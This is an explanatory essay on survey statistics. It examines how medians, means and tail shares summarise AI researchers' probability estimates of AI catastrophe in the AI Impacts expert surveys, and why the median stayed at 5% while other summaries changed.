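# Medians, Means and Tail Shares in Surveys of Expert Opinion on AI Catastrophe

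## The surveys, their questions and four ways to summarise the answers

Surveys of expert opinion on AI catastrophe ask researchers for the percentage chance that advanced AI ends in disaster for humanity. The longest-running is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has led in four waves (2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024). Each wave produces hundreds or thousands of answers, but newspapers and policy papers nearly always quote a single number to summarise them.

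How much opinion seems to have changed between surveys depends on which summary is used. The median respondent gave a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction in 2016, 2022 and 2023. According to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, the mean of the same answers rose from 9% to 14% and then fell back to 9%, and the share of respondents who gave 10% or more fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023.

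### Who answered

For the 2016 wave, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) set out to survey everyone who published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two of the leading machine-learning conferences. They contacted 1,634 authors, and 352 (21%) responded.

The 2022 wave drew again on the same two conferences, the first by then renamed NeurIPS. Another team wanted to survey the same people, so the organisers randomly split the 2021 authors between the two projects. AI Impacts wrote to about 4,271 researchers and received 738 responses, some of them partial, a response rate of 17%.

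In 2023 the organisers stopped halving the list and added four more venues, which makes the results harder to compare with those from 2022. They collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066 of them, of which 18,459 worked. Of the people at those addresses, 2,778 responded, or 15%. In a small pilot, people offered $50 had responded much more often than people offered nothing, so the organisers extended the offer to everyone. The share of respondents who finished the survey rose from 73% in 2022 to 95% in 2023. The 2024 wave had 1,580 respondents, according to AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

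About five in six of the people invited in 2022 and 2023 did not respond, so the results could be biased if non-respondents hold different views. To limit this bias, the 2023 invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk. Grace and colleagues also compared a sample of respondents with a sample of non-respondents. People who worked in industry were 61% as common among the respondents, and women 66% as common. Authors with at least 1,000 citations responded at 69% of the base rate. However, the organisers found only modest links between most such traits and people's opinions.

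The more obvious worry is that people already alarmed about AI are more likely to respond. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Grace addresses this by looking only at respondents who had given the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines little or very little thought. Their median on the extinction questions was also 5%. This is a good defence of the median, but a much weaker one of the mean or the share above a threshold, because a modest surplus of very worried respondents could raise both without changing the median.

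### The questions

The surveys include two kinds of question about catastrophe. The older, the long-run impact question, dates from 2016 and uses the concept of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the survey's term for unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The definition requires only that such machines be feasible, not that anyone adopt them.

Respondents are asked to assume that HLMI "will at some point exist" and then to answer "How positive or negative do you expect the overall impact of this to be", with impact meaning the effect "on humanity, in the long run". They divide 100% probability among five kinds of impact, listed from best to worst. The first is "extremely good", with fast-growing human flourishing as the example, and the last is "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example. Between them are a roughly neutral outcome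 and two milder ones, "on balance good" and "on balance bad". The 5% median is for the "extremely bad" category.

The layout of the form may also affect the answers. The questionnaire for AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) gives each of the five outcomes a box that starts at 0 and shows a running total underneath. A respondent who spread 100 points over the other four outcomes and never touched the last box therefore gave "extremely bad" a probability of zero, and could raise it only by taking points from another outcome.

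All respondents to the 2022 and 2023 surveys were meant to receive the long-run impact question, which got 559 answers in 2022 and 2,704 in 2023.

The second kind, the extinction questions, dates from 2022 and has three variants. All three begin "What probability do you put on" and name the same outcome, "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They differ in the cause they give for that outcome, and one adds a deadline.

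| Variant | Wording of the cause | Deadline | Answers, 2022 | Answers, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | "future AI advances causing" | none | 149 | 1,321 |
| Loss of control | "human inability to control future advanced AI systems causing" | none | 162 | 661 |
| Hundred-year | "future AI advances causing" | "within the next 100 years" | new in 2023 | 655 |

No respondent saw more than one variant. The survey software assigned the variants at random, and in 2023 about half of the respondents received the general wording and about a quarter received each of the other two. The three 2023 groups add up to 2,637 people, or 95% of all respondents, so the small counts do not mean that most people skipped the subject, as critics have sometimes assumed. In 2022, AI Impacts put these questions to only a subset of respondents and collected 311 answers in all.

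Random assignment makes each group a fair sample of everyone who took the survey, so a gap between the answers to two variants reflects either the wording or chance. Because different people answer each variant, the groups' answers may also be logically inconsistent. A person should think extinction through loss of control no more likely than extinction through AI in general, but a group asked about loss of control can easily give a higher estimate than another group asked about AI in general.

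The two kinds of question are similar, but the extinction questions do not ask respondents to assume HLMI, and they ask for a single probability instead of having respondents divide 100 points among outcomes. Neither kind asks about literal extinction alone. The 100-point question mentions it only as an example of an extremely bad outcome, and the extinction questions combine it with permanent disempowerment. Grace concedes in the AI Impacts FAQ that it is unclear how much of the probability respondents meant for extinction itself, and some respondents wrote in other dangers.

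### Five answers, four summaries

Suppose that five researchers answer one of these questions with 1%, 2%, 5%, 20% and 50%.

The median is the answer of the person in the middle once the answers are in order, which here is 5%. (With an even number of people, the convention is to go halfway between the two in the middle.)

The mean is the sum of the answers divided by the number of people: 78 divided by 5, or 15.6%.

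The geometric mean of the five answers is the fifth root of their product. The product is 10,000, so the geometric mean is about 6.3%. Averaging the logarithms of the answers and then reversing the logarithm gives the same result. On this scale, going from 1% to 2% counts as much as going from 25% to 50%, because both are doublings. The method works only if every answer is above zero.

A tail share is the percentage of people whose answer is at or above a chosen threshold. Two of the five researchers gave 10% or more, so the tail share at 10% is 40%. Counting answers equal to the threshold can make a large difference when many people choose the same round number. The tail share at 5% is 60%, but only 40% of the researchers gave more than 5%.

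There is no need to settle on one threshold. The exceedance curve plots the tail share for every possible threshold from 0% to 100%. It starts at the top, where everybody is at or above zero, and steps down each time the threshold passes somebody's answer. For the five researchers it looks like this:

| Threshold | Share at or above it | Area under this stretch |
|---|---|---|
| from 0% to 1% | 100% | 1 × 1.0 = 1.0 |
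| above 1%, up to 2% | 80% | 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 |
| above 2%, up to 5% | 60% | 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 |
| above 5%, up to 20% | 40% | 15 × 0.4 = 6.0 |
| above 20%, up to 50% | 20% | 30 × 0.2 = 6.0 |
| above 50% | 0% | 0 |

Three of the four summaries can be read from this curve. The median is 5%, the threshold at which the curve drops from 60% to 40% and so crosses one half. A tail share is the height of the curve at a chosen threshold, so the tail share at 10% is 40%. The mean is the whole area under the curve, which is the sum of the right-hand column, 15.6.

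The area rule holds because each of the five researchers adds a strip whose length is their answer. A researcher who answers 20% is at or above every threshold from 0% to 20%, so their strip is 20 units long and one fifth high. The five strips have a total area of (1 + 2 + 5 + 20 + 50) ÷ 5, which is the mean of the answers. In general, mean = ∫ S(t) dt, taken from 0 to 100, where S(t) is the share of researchers at or above threshold t.

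The geometric mean can be calculated from the same curve, with the base-10 logarithm of the threshold on the horizontal axis. If the axis starts at 1%, the lowest answer in the list, the area under the curve is 0.8. The geometric mean is therefore 10 to the power 0.8, or 6.3%.

The curve also largely explains how a median can stay the same while other summaries change. The median depends only on where the curve crosses one half. In the example, 12 of the 15.6 units of area lie to the right of that crossing, and all 12 come from two people. Five other researchers who answered 4%, 4%, 5%, 6% and 6% would have the same median of 5%, but their mean would be 5% and none of them would be above 10%. Anyone who saw only the two medians would think the groups were equally worried.

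### Describing opinions and pooling them

Which summary is best depends on its purpose. A summary can describe a population, showing what AI researchers think and how far they disagree, or it can pool their answers into a single best estimate of the probability, for someone who has to make a decision with only these answers to go on.

A description is good if it matches what the researchers believe, whereas a pooled estimate is good if it comes close to the truth about AI. A skewed sample, a confusing question or a summary that hides disagreement can spoil a description, but even a perfect census of researchers could still yield a bad pooled estimate. In their chart of forecasts for the arrival of HLMI, Grace and colleagues drew a narrower confidence band for 2023 than for 2022. They explain that the larger sample gave a more precise estimate of the average respondent's view, and that the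 respondents had not moved any closer to one another. Ten times as many respondents would narrow the band further without making the researchers any better at forecasting.

Since 2016 the survey's organisers have forecast the date of HLMI by fitting a probability curve to each respondent's answers and averaging the curves into one "aggregate forecast". Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both steps call for judgement. The catastrophe questions need no curve-fitting, because each respondent gives a single number for the outcome, but the organisers still have to choose how to average those numbers.

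A summary can be good for describing opinions and poor for pooling them into one estimate, or the reverse. Nobody in the list of five answered 15.6% or 6.3%, so either figure is a slightly odd description of what "researchers think", and it hides the fact that one person said 1% and another 50%. That is no objection to using either figure for pooling. Picking one of the five at random and adopting that person's view gives an overall chance of exactly 15.6%, so the mean is a natural estimate for anyone who cannot tell which of the five to trust. Whether it is the best estimate depends largely on how much weight the person at 50% deserves, whereas describing the answers only requires recording that someone gave that one.

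Grace and colleagues warn against treating the pooled number as a reliable guide to the truth. Their respondents are experts in AI with no special training in forecasting, and their answers differed so much that few can be close to right. But in other fields, the average of many noisy guesses has sometimes been fairly accurate. In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace gives two reasons for running the survey. The first is that people have often claimed that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and the answers refute this even if every one of them is a poor forecast. The second is that policy rests on guesses about the future anyway, and the guesses of many informed people are often better than those of whoever is in charge. Only the second reason depends on the pooled estimate having some value as a forecast.

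Whether researchers grew more worried from one survey wave to the next is also a question about the population of researchers, so it can be answered correctly even if all of them are wrong about AI.

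## Why the median stays at five percent

The median answer to the long-run impact question was 5% in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 waves. But the mean and the share of respondents who answered 10% or more both changed, so AI researchers' answers cannot have stayed the same. The median stayed at 5% partly because it depends on so few of the answers, and partly because people tend to favor certain numbers.

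### Only the middle answer counts

Put the 559 answers from 2022 in order and the median is the 280th. The other 558 matter only through the side of the middle on which they fall. (The median is therefore one researcher's answer, and not the percentage of researchers who expect a catastrophe, a misreading that Grace warns against in AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023).)

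In 2022, 48% of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more. The median would have been 5% whether they had all answered 10% or all answered 100%, although in the second case the mean would have been at least 48%. AI Impacts reports that the share answering 50% or more rose from 3% in 2016 to 9% in 2022, yet the median stayed at 5%. A quarter of the 2022 respondents answered 0%, and the median would still have been 5% if they had all answered 4%.

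This explains how the median can miss large changes, but not why it was exactly 5% three times. Different people answered in each wave, so if they had given answers like 3.7% and 6.2%, the median would have varied a little between waves even if opinion in the field had not changed.

### Round numbers

People rarely give answers like 3.7%. In *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys* (2010), the economists Charles Manski and Francesca Molinari studied questions that ask for the percentage chance of a future event, using the Health and Retirement Study, a long-running survey of older Americans. They found strong evidence that respondents round, giving one value whenever the real number lies in an interval around it. As a result, answers bunch on a few round numbers, a pattern called heaping.

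Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2022) found in *Tail and center rounding of probabilistic expectations in the Health and Retirement Study* that answers cluster at multiples of 10 and 5, but that about half of respondents give finer answers near the ends of the scale than in the middle. Only about 5% do the opposite. Someone who would never write 47% may well write 2%. In the AI surveys, 5% is near the bottom of the scale, where people also answer 1%, 2% and 3%. The next popular answer above 5% is 10%.

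In 2022 the median was 5%, so no more than half of the respondents answered above 5%. Since 48% answered 10% or more, at most about two respondents in a hundred could have answered 6%, 7%, 8% or 9%.

Heaping also hides changes in what individuals believe. A researcher whose real guess goes from 4% to 6% will probably write 5% both times. Some round answers are also barely estimates. The economist Carola Binder (2015) compared consumers' inflation forecasts with actual inflation and found that multiples of 5 made up 49% of the forecasts but only 10% of the actual rates. She argues that people who are very unsure choose round numbers to convey their uncertainty. She adds that some round answers are precise, as in 1990, when inflation was near 5% and many people forecast 5%. Nobody can tell whether a single "5%" on an AI survey is a considered estimate or means "small, but I wouldn't rule it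 out".

Rounding habits seem to persist. Giustinelli and colleagues found that each person's rounding pattern was quite stable between 2002 and 2014. Rounding is therefore unlikely to create a false change between survey waves, though it can easily hide a real one.

### When the median moves

When answers heap on round numbers, the median stays at one of them while opinion shifts, then jumps to another. It stays at 5% as long as more than half of the respondents answer 5% or more and fewer than half answer above 5%. In that case, the vertical drop at 5% on the exceedance curve begins above the halfway line and ends below it.

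In 2022, the share of respondents who answered 10% or more was two percentage points short of half, a gap of about a dozen people among 559 answers. If a dozen of the respondents who answered 5% or less had written 10%, the median would have doubled to 10%.

In 2023 the share of respondents who gave 10% or more had shrunk to 38%. About 325 more of the 2,704 respondents would have had to answer in that range for the median to reach 10%. According to Grace and colleagues, 57.8% gave 5% or more, so the median would have fallen below 5% if about 210 of them had answered below 5%. Newspapers reported 5% for both waves, although the median had been close to doubling in the previous wave and was closer to falling in 2023.

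If the extra dozen people had responded in 2022, the reported medians would have been 5%, 10% and 5%. There would have been stories about concern doubling and then halving, even though the answers would have been almost the same.

Jumps like this do occur in the survey, between groups who saw slightly different questions. In 2023 the share who gave at least 10% was 47% for the general extinction question and 51% for the loss-of-control question, but the median doubled from 5% to 10%. The 2022 survey had the same two medians, and Grace (2022) found it odd that the narrower question had the higher one. She suggested that this might just be because different people answered and "the median is quite near the divide between 5% and 10%".

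The median can also fall below 5%. Grace and colleagues report that 62.3% of researchers with at least 100 citations gave an answer of 5% or more, but only 48.0% of people who had worked in their field for 20 years or more did. Since fewer than half of that last group reached 5%, their median must be lower. Among those with at least ten years in the field, the share is 51.4%, which keeps their median at 5%. These two experience groups overlap heavily and their shares differ by only 3.4 points, so their medians differ mostly because the shares happen to fall on opposite sides of 50%. Baobao Zhang and colleagues, who surveyed similar researchers in 2019 with a reworded question, got a median of 2%, though AI Impacts cautions that the wording makes the two results hard to compare.

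### How uncertain is a median?

For a large sample, the textbook standard error of the median is roughly 1 ÷ (2f√n), where n is the number of answers and f is the density of answers at the median. The more closely answers cluster around the median, the more precisely the sample estimates it.

The density f has no sensible value when answers heap on round numbers. In 2023 about a fifth of respondents gave answers at or just above 5%, nearly all of them presumably exactly 5%, where the density is infinite. Probably nobody answered 5.5%, which would make the density there zero. Ma, Genton and Parzen (2011), in *Asymptotic properties of sample quantiles of discrete distributions*, point out that the usual bell-curve theory for medians no longer holds once a sample contains ties, and these samples contain many.

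Statisticians commonly use the bootstrap to avoid an awkward formula. They draw 559 answers at random from the original 559, returning each one before drawing the next, and compute the median. They repeat this thousands of times, and the spread of the resulting medians measures the uncertainty.

For 2022 the result would be lopsided, because in roughly one redraw out of six the 10%-or-more group would reach half and the median would be 10%. A 95% interval would therefore extend to 10%, though almost no redraws would give a median between 5% and 10%. For 2023 the 10%-or-more group is nearly 13 standard errors short of half, and the share at 5% or more is about 8 standard errors above half. Practically every redraw would give 5%, so the bootstrap standard error would be zero. That is correct for the round number the middle researcher would write, but it doesn't mean that anyone knows that researcher's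 belief with perfect precision.

A larger sample does not settle the median when the population is evenly split. If exactly half of all AI researchers would answer 5% or less and the other half 10% or more, the true median is 5% by the usual definition (the lowest answer that at least half the population is at or below). But a random sample will have a median of 5% about half the time and 10% the other half, whether it has a thousand respondents or a million. *Bootstrapping sample quantiles of discrete data* (Jentsch and Leucht, 2016) shows that the ordinary bootstrap also fails in this case.

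The bootstrap fails because it treats the sample as if it were the population. A sample with slightly too many high answers will produce a median of 10% in most redraws, and one with slightly too few will produce 5% in most, though the true odds are even. The bootstrap's odds depend on the sample and could be anything from 0 to 100%. Chen, Zhang and colleagues, in *Upper- and Lower-quantile Functions with an Emphasis on Discrete Populations*, trace the failure to the shape of the distribution. The standard theory needs a smooth curve, but heaped answers produce one that rises in steps.

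Jentsch and Leucht prove that one remedy is to make each redraw much smaller than the original sample. In a small redraw, the noise outweighs a slight imbalance in the data, so the medians split about evenly, as they should. The resulting intervals tend to be too wide, which Jentsch and Leucht correct with a randomisation step.

A 52 to 48 split among 559 answers is close enough to even that it can make the median unstable, and the problem is worse in smaller surveys. Grace and colleagues quote a 2022 study by Ezra Karger and colleagues that surveyed 59 specialists in AI, nuclear and biological risks. The AI experts, who were only some of that group, gave a median of 3% for extinction from AI by 2100, with a bootstrapped 95% interval from 0.49% to 10.00%. The upper end may be exactly 10% because respondents tend to give round numbers.

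### Interpolated medians

Economists who track inflation expectations ran into this problem long ago. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York asks about 1,200 Americans each month how much they expect prices to change, and nearly all answer in whole numbers. According to *An Overview of the Survey of Consumer Expectations* (2017), the raw median of such answers tends to either stay the same or jump by a percentage point or more. The bank publishes an interpolated median instead.

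The method replaces the staircase with a sloping line. For each answer x that somebody gave, compute C(x), the share of respondents below x plus half of the share exactly at x. Counting half of the people at x amounts to placing the whole heap at its own midpoint. Then find the two neighbouring answers L and H whose values of C lie on either side of one half, and draw a straight line between them:

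m = L + (H − L) × [0.5 − C(L)] ÷ [C(H) − C(L)]

The table shows two invented groups of 100 researchers that match the published figures for the 2022 and 2023 waves. In 2022, 25% of respondents gave a probability of zero and 48% gave 10% or more. In 2023, 58% gave 5% or more and 38% gave 10% or more. The remaining details are made up.

| Answer | Group like 2022 | Group like 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25 | 30 |
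| 1% | 10 | 12 |
| 5% | 17 | 20 |
| 10% | 20 | 18 |
| 20% or more | 28 | 20 |

Both groups have a raw median of 5%. In the 2022-like group, C(5%) is 25 + 10 + 8.5 = 43.5% and C(10%) is 52 + 10 = 62%. Since 50% falls between these values, the interpolated median is 5 + 5 × 6.5 ÷ 18.5, or about 6.8%. In the 2023-like group, C(1%) is 36% and C(5%) is 52%, so the interpolated median is 1 + 4 × 14 ÷ 16 = 4.5%.

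So the interpolated median falls by about a third while the raw median does not move. The exact numbers depend on the invented rows. If 20 people in the group resembling 2022 had answered 1% and only 7 had answered 5%, its interpolated median would have been 5.6%. The organisers have published the anonymised answers, so anyone can compute the real figures.

The New York Fed's *Survey of Consumer Expectations (SCE): Frequently Asked Questions* describes interpolated medians as common practice for whole-number answers, and the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) interpolates its median weekly earnings within intervals $50 wide. Interpolated medians also behave better statistically. Ma and colleagues show that medians based on C(x) follow a bell curve or, when the sloping line changes direction at the median, a bell curve with a different width on each side. Because of this second case, Jentsch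 and Leucht still recommend the smaller redraws when bootstrapping interpolated medians.

Interpolation cannot recover beliefs that nobody wrote down. It assumes that opinion is spread evenly between the heaps, which may not be true. Giustinelli and colleagues take a more cautious approach in the Health and Retirement Study. They use a person's other answers to infer how coarsely that person rounds, then replace each answer with the whole interval of beliefs it could represent. If "5%" can mean anything from 2.5% to 7.5%, the median belief was somewhere in that range in both 2022 and 2023, and we cannot locate it more precisely from the raw medians.

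### What the median does well

For all that, the median has real strengths, and some of them matter a good deal for this question.

One reason the median stays at five percent is that it does not depend on how people write down tiny probabilities. A researcher who thinks the chance is one in a million might enter 0% or 1%, and both are below the median. Grace says in the AI Impacts FAQ that she would not be surprised if many of the 0% and 1% entries stood for tiny fractions of a percent, and that this makes no difference to the median.

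A harder objection is that people who answer 5% might mean a much smaller probability. Karger and colleagues found that college graduates gave extinction estimates almost a million times lower when the question included examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and asked for odds in the form "1 in X". Grace replies that a person who means 0.0001% and wants a whole number would naturally write 0 or 1, and that it is hard to see why they would write 5. She adds that many other respondents wrote 10% or 50%, which can hardly be failed attempts at a tiny number. Her reply seems right about rounding. It is less convincing if people are simply bad at using the low end of the scale and would revise all their answers after seeing examples. But so far as Grace knows, only one study has found this effect, and in the AI survey the people who had thought most about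 the subject gave somewhat higher numbers.

Careless extreme answers also have little effect on the median. If someone misreads the order of the five outcomes and puts 60% on "extremely bad" by mistake, the slip moves the median no more than any other answer above 5% would. The New York Fed gives this reason for preferring medians, but it reports means for questions with answers between 0 and 100, where no outlier can be very far out. The AI questions have the same limits, so this protection matters less for them than for something like inflation forecasts. But in a wave as finely balanced as 2022, a dozen slips in the same direction would have been enough to make the median jump.

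The median is also robust to people abandoning the survey. In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace works through the worst case for 2023, when about 5% of those who started did not finish. If they were the 5% least concerned about AI, then out of every 100 people who started, the 5 missing ones belong at the bottom of the list. The true median is then the 45th of the remaining 95 people, at about the 47.5th percentile of the answers. If the least concerned 5% of those who finished also skipped the extinction question, its true median is at about the 45th percentile. The answer at both percentiles is still 5%.

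The median stays at 5% because many respondents gave exactly that answer. In 2023 only 42.2% of respondents to the long-run impact question answered below 5%, so adding some lower answers would not have changed the median. Even if all the missing people had answered below 5%, they would have had to make up about 13.5% of everyone who started before the median fell.

The same calculation is much less reassuring for 2022, when only 73% of respondents finished the survey and 559 of the 738 answered the long-run impact question. If the quarter who didn't answer would all have given the lowest answers, the true median would be at about the 34th percentile of the recorded answers. A quarter of the recorded answers were zeros, so that value is above zero, but it could be anything up to 5%.

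The bound covers only people who started the survey, and about 85% of those invited in 2023 never did. In a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2024) considered what would happen if worried researchers were three times as likely to respond as the rest. The true share giving a probability of 10% or more would then be about 20%, rather than the 40% the survey showed. He thought a threefold effect was implausibly large because the invitation described the survey as being about progress in AI.

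A much smaller effect would shift the median, though. If researchers inclined to answer 5% or more were about 1.4 times as likely to respond as the others (say, 17% of them against 13%), then only half of all researchers would hold that view, and the median would be close to falling below 5%. Response rates did differ that much between other groups. For example, people in industry were far less common among respondents than among non-respondents. But there is no direct evidence of such a gap between worried and unworried researchers.

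Grace's best reply is still the 5% median among respondents who had thought little about the issue. At least half of that group must have answered 5% or more, so an excess of enthusiasts in the sample cannot explain the result. Respondents who had thought a lot or a great deal about the issue were more worried, with a median of 9%.

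## The share of respondents who answer ten percent or more

A median of 5% doesn't show how many researchers think a catastrophe is much more likely than that, but a tail share does. On the long-run impact question, 48% of 559 respondents answered 10% or more in 2022, as did 38% of 2,704 in 2023.

The exceedance curve therefore came down by ten points at the 10% threshold, although it still crossed the halfway line at 5%.

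### The published shares

The organisers have published tail shares at several thresholds, but the thresholds differ between waves. The single figures in the table are the ones they published, and the limits and ranges follow from their other results.

| Answer to "extremely bad" | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 0% | at least half | 75% | at least 64% |
| 5% or more | at least half | 50% to 75% | 58% |
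| 10% or more | at most half | 48% | 38% |
| 25% or more | 3% to 50% | 9% to 48% | about 10% |
| 50% or more | 3% | 9% | at most about 10% |

The 2016 median was 5%, so at least half of that year's respondents gave 5% or more, and at most half gave more than 5%. In 2023, 64% of respondents gave a non-zero probability to both the best and the worst outcome, so at least 64% gave a non-zero probability to the worst. Grace and colleagues reported in their January 2024 preprint that one in ten of the 2023 respondents gave 25% or more, so at most one in ten gave 50% or more.

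The 2016 share at 10% or more and the 2023 share at 50% or more are the two missing numbers that matter for the trend. For 2016, the 2017 paper by Grace and colleagues gives only the median for this outcome, and AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) shows the answers in a chart without giving the numbers. The 2023 share appears in neither the 2023 paper nor AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), but anyone could calculate it from the released answers.

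As a result, no threshold has an exact share for all three waves. The share at 50% or more rose from 2016 to 2022, and the share at 10% or more fell from 2022 to 2023, but the table doesn't establish that concern rose and then fell. Based on the table alone, the share at 10% or more could already have been 48% in 2016, and the share at 50% or more could still have been 9% in 2023.

### Is the fall from 48% to 38% larger than chance?

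Sampling alone would have changed the share a little between waves. The standard error of a share p among n respondents is √(p(1 − p) ÷ n). This formula works well here, unlike the one for the median, because each answer is counted only as at least ten percent or not, so it doesn't matter how many people gave the same round number.

The standard error is √(0.48 × 0.52 ÷ 559), or 2.1 percentage points, for 2022 and √(0.38 × 0.62 ÷ 2,704), or 0.9 points, for 2023. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares, about 2.3 points. The fall of 10 points is therefore about 4.3 standard errors. If the true share had been the same in both years, a gap that large in either direction would occur in fewer than one in 50,000 pairs of surveys. The 95% interval for the fall is 10 ± 1.96 × 2.3, or roughly 5.5 to 14.5 points.

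Most of that uncertainty comes from the smaller 2022 sample, so even a far larger 2023 survey would have narrowed the interval only slightly. The calculation also treats the two groups as separate people, although some researchers have taken the survey more than once. This overlap probably makes the test slightly too cautious, because the same person tends to give similar answers each time.

So chance alone is a poor explanation for the fall. But the test assumes that each wave was a random sample of the same population, which is doubtful for several reasons.

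The most obvious possible explanation for the fall from 48% to 38% is the addition of four venues in 2023. According to Grace and colleagues, 58% of that year's participants had published at NeurIPS or ICML, the two original conferences. If this group's share had stayed at 48%, the other 42% of participants would have needed a share of about 24%, half as high, to bring the total down to 38%. That seems unlikely. The organisers say that the two groups held very similar opinions, and their forecast dates for HLMI differed by only about three months. However, the organisers' published comparison covers dates for AI milestones and omits the long-run impact question.

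People who gave up partway through are a bigger worry. In 2022, 179 of the 738 people who started the survey did not answer this question, whereas almost everyone did in 2023. If those 179 were as worried as the rest, their absence did not affect the share. If only about a quarter of them would have answered 10% or more, the 2022 share for everyone who started would have been 42%, and the fall would shrink to about 4 points. For the fall to disappear, only about 11 of the 179 could have answered 10% or more, which is hard to believe.

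AI Impacts also changed its payments, trying different ones in 2022 before settling on $50 for the final round, then offering everyone $50 in 2023. Money plausibly attracts people with no strong feelings about the subject. Suppose that the true share was 38% in both years and that the 2023 sample was representative. If researchers who would answer 10% or more had been 1.5 times as likely as the others to take part in 2022, that year's share would have come out at 48%. Nobody has evidence of an effect that large, but it is conceivable, and a smaller one, together with the dropouts, could explain much of the fall.

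AI Impacts also lists some changes to the order and flow of the questions in 2023, and earlier questions can affect later answers. The safest reading is that 2023 respondents were less likely than 2022 respondents to give 10% or more, and that some unknown part of the gap reflects who answered and how.

### The rise at fifty percent

The increase at the top of the scale is based on fewer people but more similar samples. Grace (2017), in *AI hopes and fears in numbers*, counts 355 answers to the question in 2016, slightly more than the 352 respondents in the published paper. Three percent of 355 is about 11 people, and nine percent of the 559 answers in 2022 is about 50.

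The same calculation gives a standard error of 1.5 points for the difference, so the rise of 6 points is about 4 standard errors, with a 95% interval of 3 to 9 points. Rounding could have exaggerated the rise, but even if the 3% was really 3.4% and the 9% was 8.6%, it would be more than 3 standard errors.

Both waves drew respondents from NeurIPS and ICML, and about three quarters of the people who started each survey reached this question. The changes that complicate the comparison between 2022 and 2023 are therefore mostly absent here.

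Another reason for caution is that nobody had chosen the 50% threshold in advance. Grace, writing for AI Impacts in 2023, picked out the growth of this group as the most notable change after comparing all the answers from the two waves. Someone who looks at a whole chart and then tests the most striking part of it will find "significant" differences too often. A crude correction is to multiply the probability of a chance result by the number of thresholds she might have picked out. With 20 thresholds, the probability would rise from about 1 in 14,000 to about 1 in 700, so the growth would still be statistically significant.

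Second, a few confused respondents can change the measured share a lot when the true share is 3%. Grace and colleagues got far more answers of 0% and 100% than they expected on a separate question about what drives AI progress, and they suspected that some respondents had misunderstood it. If two respondents in a hundred had misread the order of the five outcomes, they could account for most of the 2016 figure. But the wording was the same in both waves, so confusion explains the rise only if confusion became more common.

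### What the count leaves out

The share of respondents who answer 10% or more counts an answer of 12% the same as one of 90%, and an answer of 0% the same as one of 9%. If 40 of 100 researchers in one field answer 10% and the rest answer 0%, the share is 40% and the average answer is 4%. If 40 of 100 researchers in another field answer 90% and the rest answer 9%, the share is still 40%, but the average answer is about 41%.

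The count also ignores the other four outcomes each respondent rated, so it is not the share of pessimists. In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and 48% of those optimists still gave the worst outcome at least a 5% chance. That is about 33% of all respondents, or more than half of the 58% who gave it at least 5%. The organisers have not published the same breakdown at 10%, where the proportion of optimists is probably lower.

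A headline such as "four in ten AI researchers fear extinction" counts everyone who gives catastrophe at least a 10% chance, including someone who also gives a 70% chance to good outcomes. That person may be quite frightened or may think the risk well worth taking, and the tail share can't distinguish between the two.

### Why ten percent?

The choice of threshold can determine whether concern appears to have risen, fallen or stayed the same between two waves of a survey. Suppose that 45 of 100 researchers answer 10% or more in the first wave, and 3 of those 45 answer 50% or more. In the next wave, ten who had answered 10% answer 5%, and six who had answered 20% answer 50%. The share at 10% or more falls from 45% to 35%, the share at 50% or more rises from 3% to 9%, and the share at 5% or more doesn't change.

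This happens because the two exceedance curves cross. If one wave's curve is at least as high as the other's at every threshold, no threshold can reverse the direction of the change. The published figures are too sparse to show whether the real curves cross. For example, the share answering at least 5% was 58% in 2023, but it could have been anywhere between 50% and 75% in 2022. The change at that threshold could therefore be anywhere from a rise of 8 points to a fall of 17. Grace and colleagues report that a majority gave at least 5% in both years, which is true but suggests that nothing changed.

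It is hard to find a principle that singles out 10%, and the survey's wording offers little support for one. The questions about when AI will manage particular tasks call 10% "a small chance". In a question about whether AI systems will explain their decisions, "very unlikely" means below 10%, so a 10% risk counts as "unlikely". In another, about an intelligence explosion, "quite unlikely" covers 0 to 20%, a range that would include most of the people classed as worried under the 10% threshold. The organisers also use other thresholds. In the preprint they describe 5% or more as a nontrivial possibility and use 25% for the "very pessimistic end".

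The share of experts who answer 10% or more would be the right number to give a government that would act on a 10% risk of catastrophe but not on an 8% risk. But a 2% risk of human extinction would already justify a good deal of effort, and that share does not count the experts who answered 2%.

There are better arguments for 10% as a convention. Few people are likely to have written 10% or more when they meant one in a million, a possible problem with answers of 1%. Hundreds of respondents reach the 10% threshold, so a few careless answers matter much less than they do at 50%. Most importantly, AI Impacts had already reported the 48% figure in August 2022, more than a year before anyone answered the 2023 survey, so the organisers cannot have chosen the threshold because it showed a fall. This makes the test of the fall more trustworthy than the test of the rise at 50%, though it does not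 make 10% the right threshold for measuring concern.

Survey organisers could fix this by publishing the shares at several thresholds every time, or the whole curve, since they already have the data.

### "At least" and "more than"

The share of respondents who answer at least 10% can be noticeably larger than the share who answer more than 10%, because answers cluster on round numbers and only the first share includes people who answered exactly 10%. If answers were spread smoothly over the scale, the two shares would be almost the same.

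In 2023, 38% of respondents gave 10% or more and about 10% gave 25% or more, so the share who gave more than 10% could be anything from about 10% to 38%. If half of the roughly 28% who gave at least 10% but less than 25% wrote exactly 10%, then about 24% of respondents gave more than 10%. Someone who compared that 24% with the 48% who gave 10% or more in 2022 would conclude that concern had halved, when the share who gave 10% or more fell by only ten points.

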